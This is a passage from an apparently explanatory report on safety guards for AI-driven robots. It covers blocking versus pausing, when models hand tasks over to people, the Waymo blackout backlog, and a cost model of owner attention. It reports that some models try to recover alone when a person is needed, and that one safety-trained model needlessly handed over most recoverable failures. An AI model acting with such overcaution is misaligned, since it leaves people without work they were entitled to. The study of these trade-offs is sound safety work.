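The 5% figure is weak evidence about kitchens, where a robot often has an easy alternative after a block, such as taking the fork out of the bowl. The safety chip explained each block to the planner and left nearly all tasks achievable, whereas ProbGuard's strictest setting just stopped the robot and prevented most tasks from being completed. The number of tasks that blocking prevents therefore seems to depend largely on whether the robot has alternatives and whether the guard helps the planner find one.

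Pausing after a block is also less safe for robots than for software agents. If a verifier rejects a change to a flight booking, the booking stays as it was, and the agent can think for a minute without doing any harm. A robot that a guard stops halfway through frying an egg has to deal with the pan before it can stop to think. Its earlier actions may also have removed the safe alternatives, for instance by filling the only free surface with dirty dishes.

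### Handing over to a person

A person can often resolve what the robot can't, but models are poor at judging when to ask for help. In Cui and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 chose to recover in only 55.6% of the cases where the robot could have fixed its own mistake. The open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made the opposite error, trying to recover alone in 84.9% of the cases that needed a person. Safety training reduced this error in a smaller Qwen model from 52.8% of such cases to zero, but the model then handed over 55.6% of recoverable failures, up from 7.1%.

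Many robots may also need help at the same time. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across a third of the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a confirmation request. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

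Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that cars stopped where they were or pulled over, and that Waymo suspended its service until Sunday evening. The blackout also took down mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire.

Such a system can quickly become overloaded. Suppose 1,000 household robots share 25 remote workers, and each answer takes a worker one minute. The workers can answer 1,500 requests an hour, which is enough if each robot sends one an hour. If a power cut makes each working robot send four an hour, the workers can keep only 375 robots working (375 × 4 = 1,500). The other 625 stand still, waiting about 25 minutes for each answer. Some may be holding hot pans, so a robot should reach a resting state before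 it requests help.

An owner at home usually answers faster but may stop paying attention. Suppose again that the owner considers a fire 200 times as bad as a needless refusal, and that answering a question is a fifth as bad as a needless refusal. If the probability of a fire is p, and the owner properly considers a share d of the questions and says yes to the rest, the expected costs are:

- allowing the action: 200p
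- refusing it: 1 − p
- asking: 0.2 + 200p(1 − d)

| Share of questions the owner considers | Asking is the best choice when the probability of a fire is |
|---|---|
| 100% | between 0.1% and 80% |
| 80% | between about 0.13% and 2% |
| 50% | between 0.2% and 0.8% |
| 20% | never |

If the owner is perfectly attentive, the robot should ask about almost anything doubtful. If the owner approves even a fifth of the questions without thinking, the robot should refuse any action with more than a 2% risk of fire. Frequent questions make careless approval more likely, because an owner who has just said yes to forty harmless requests will probably say yes to the next one.

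The robot can demand less of the owner's attention by asking at a good moment and remembering the answer. SafeGate's questions are well timed because they come right after the command, when the owner is probably still listening. The robot needs to learn only once that the person in the bedroom is the owner's father, but it should check what is in the bottle every time.
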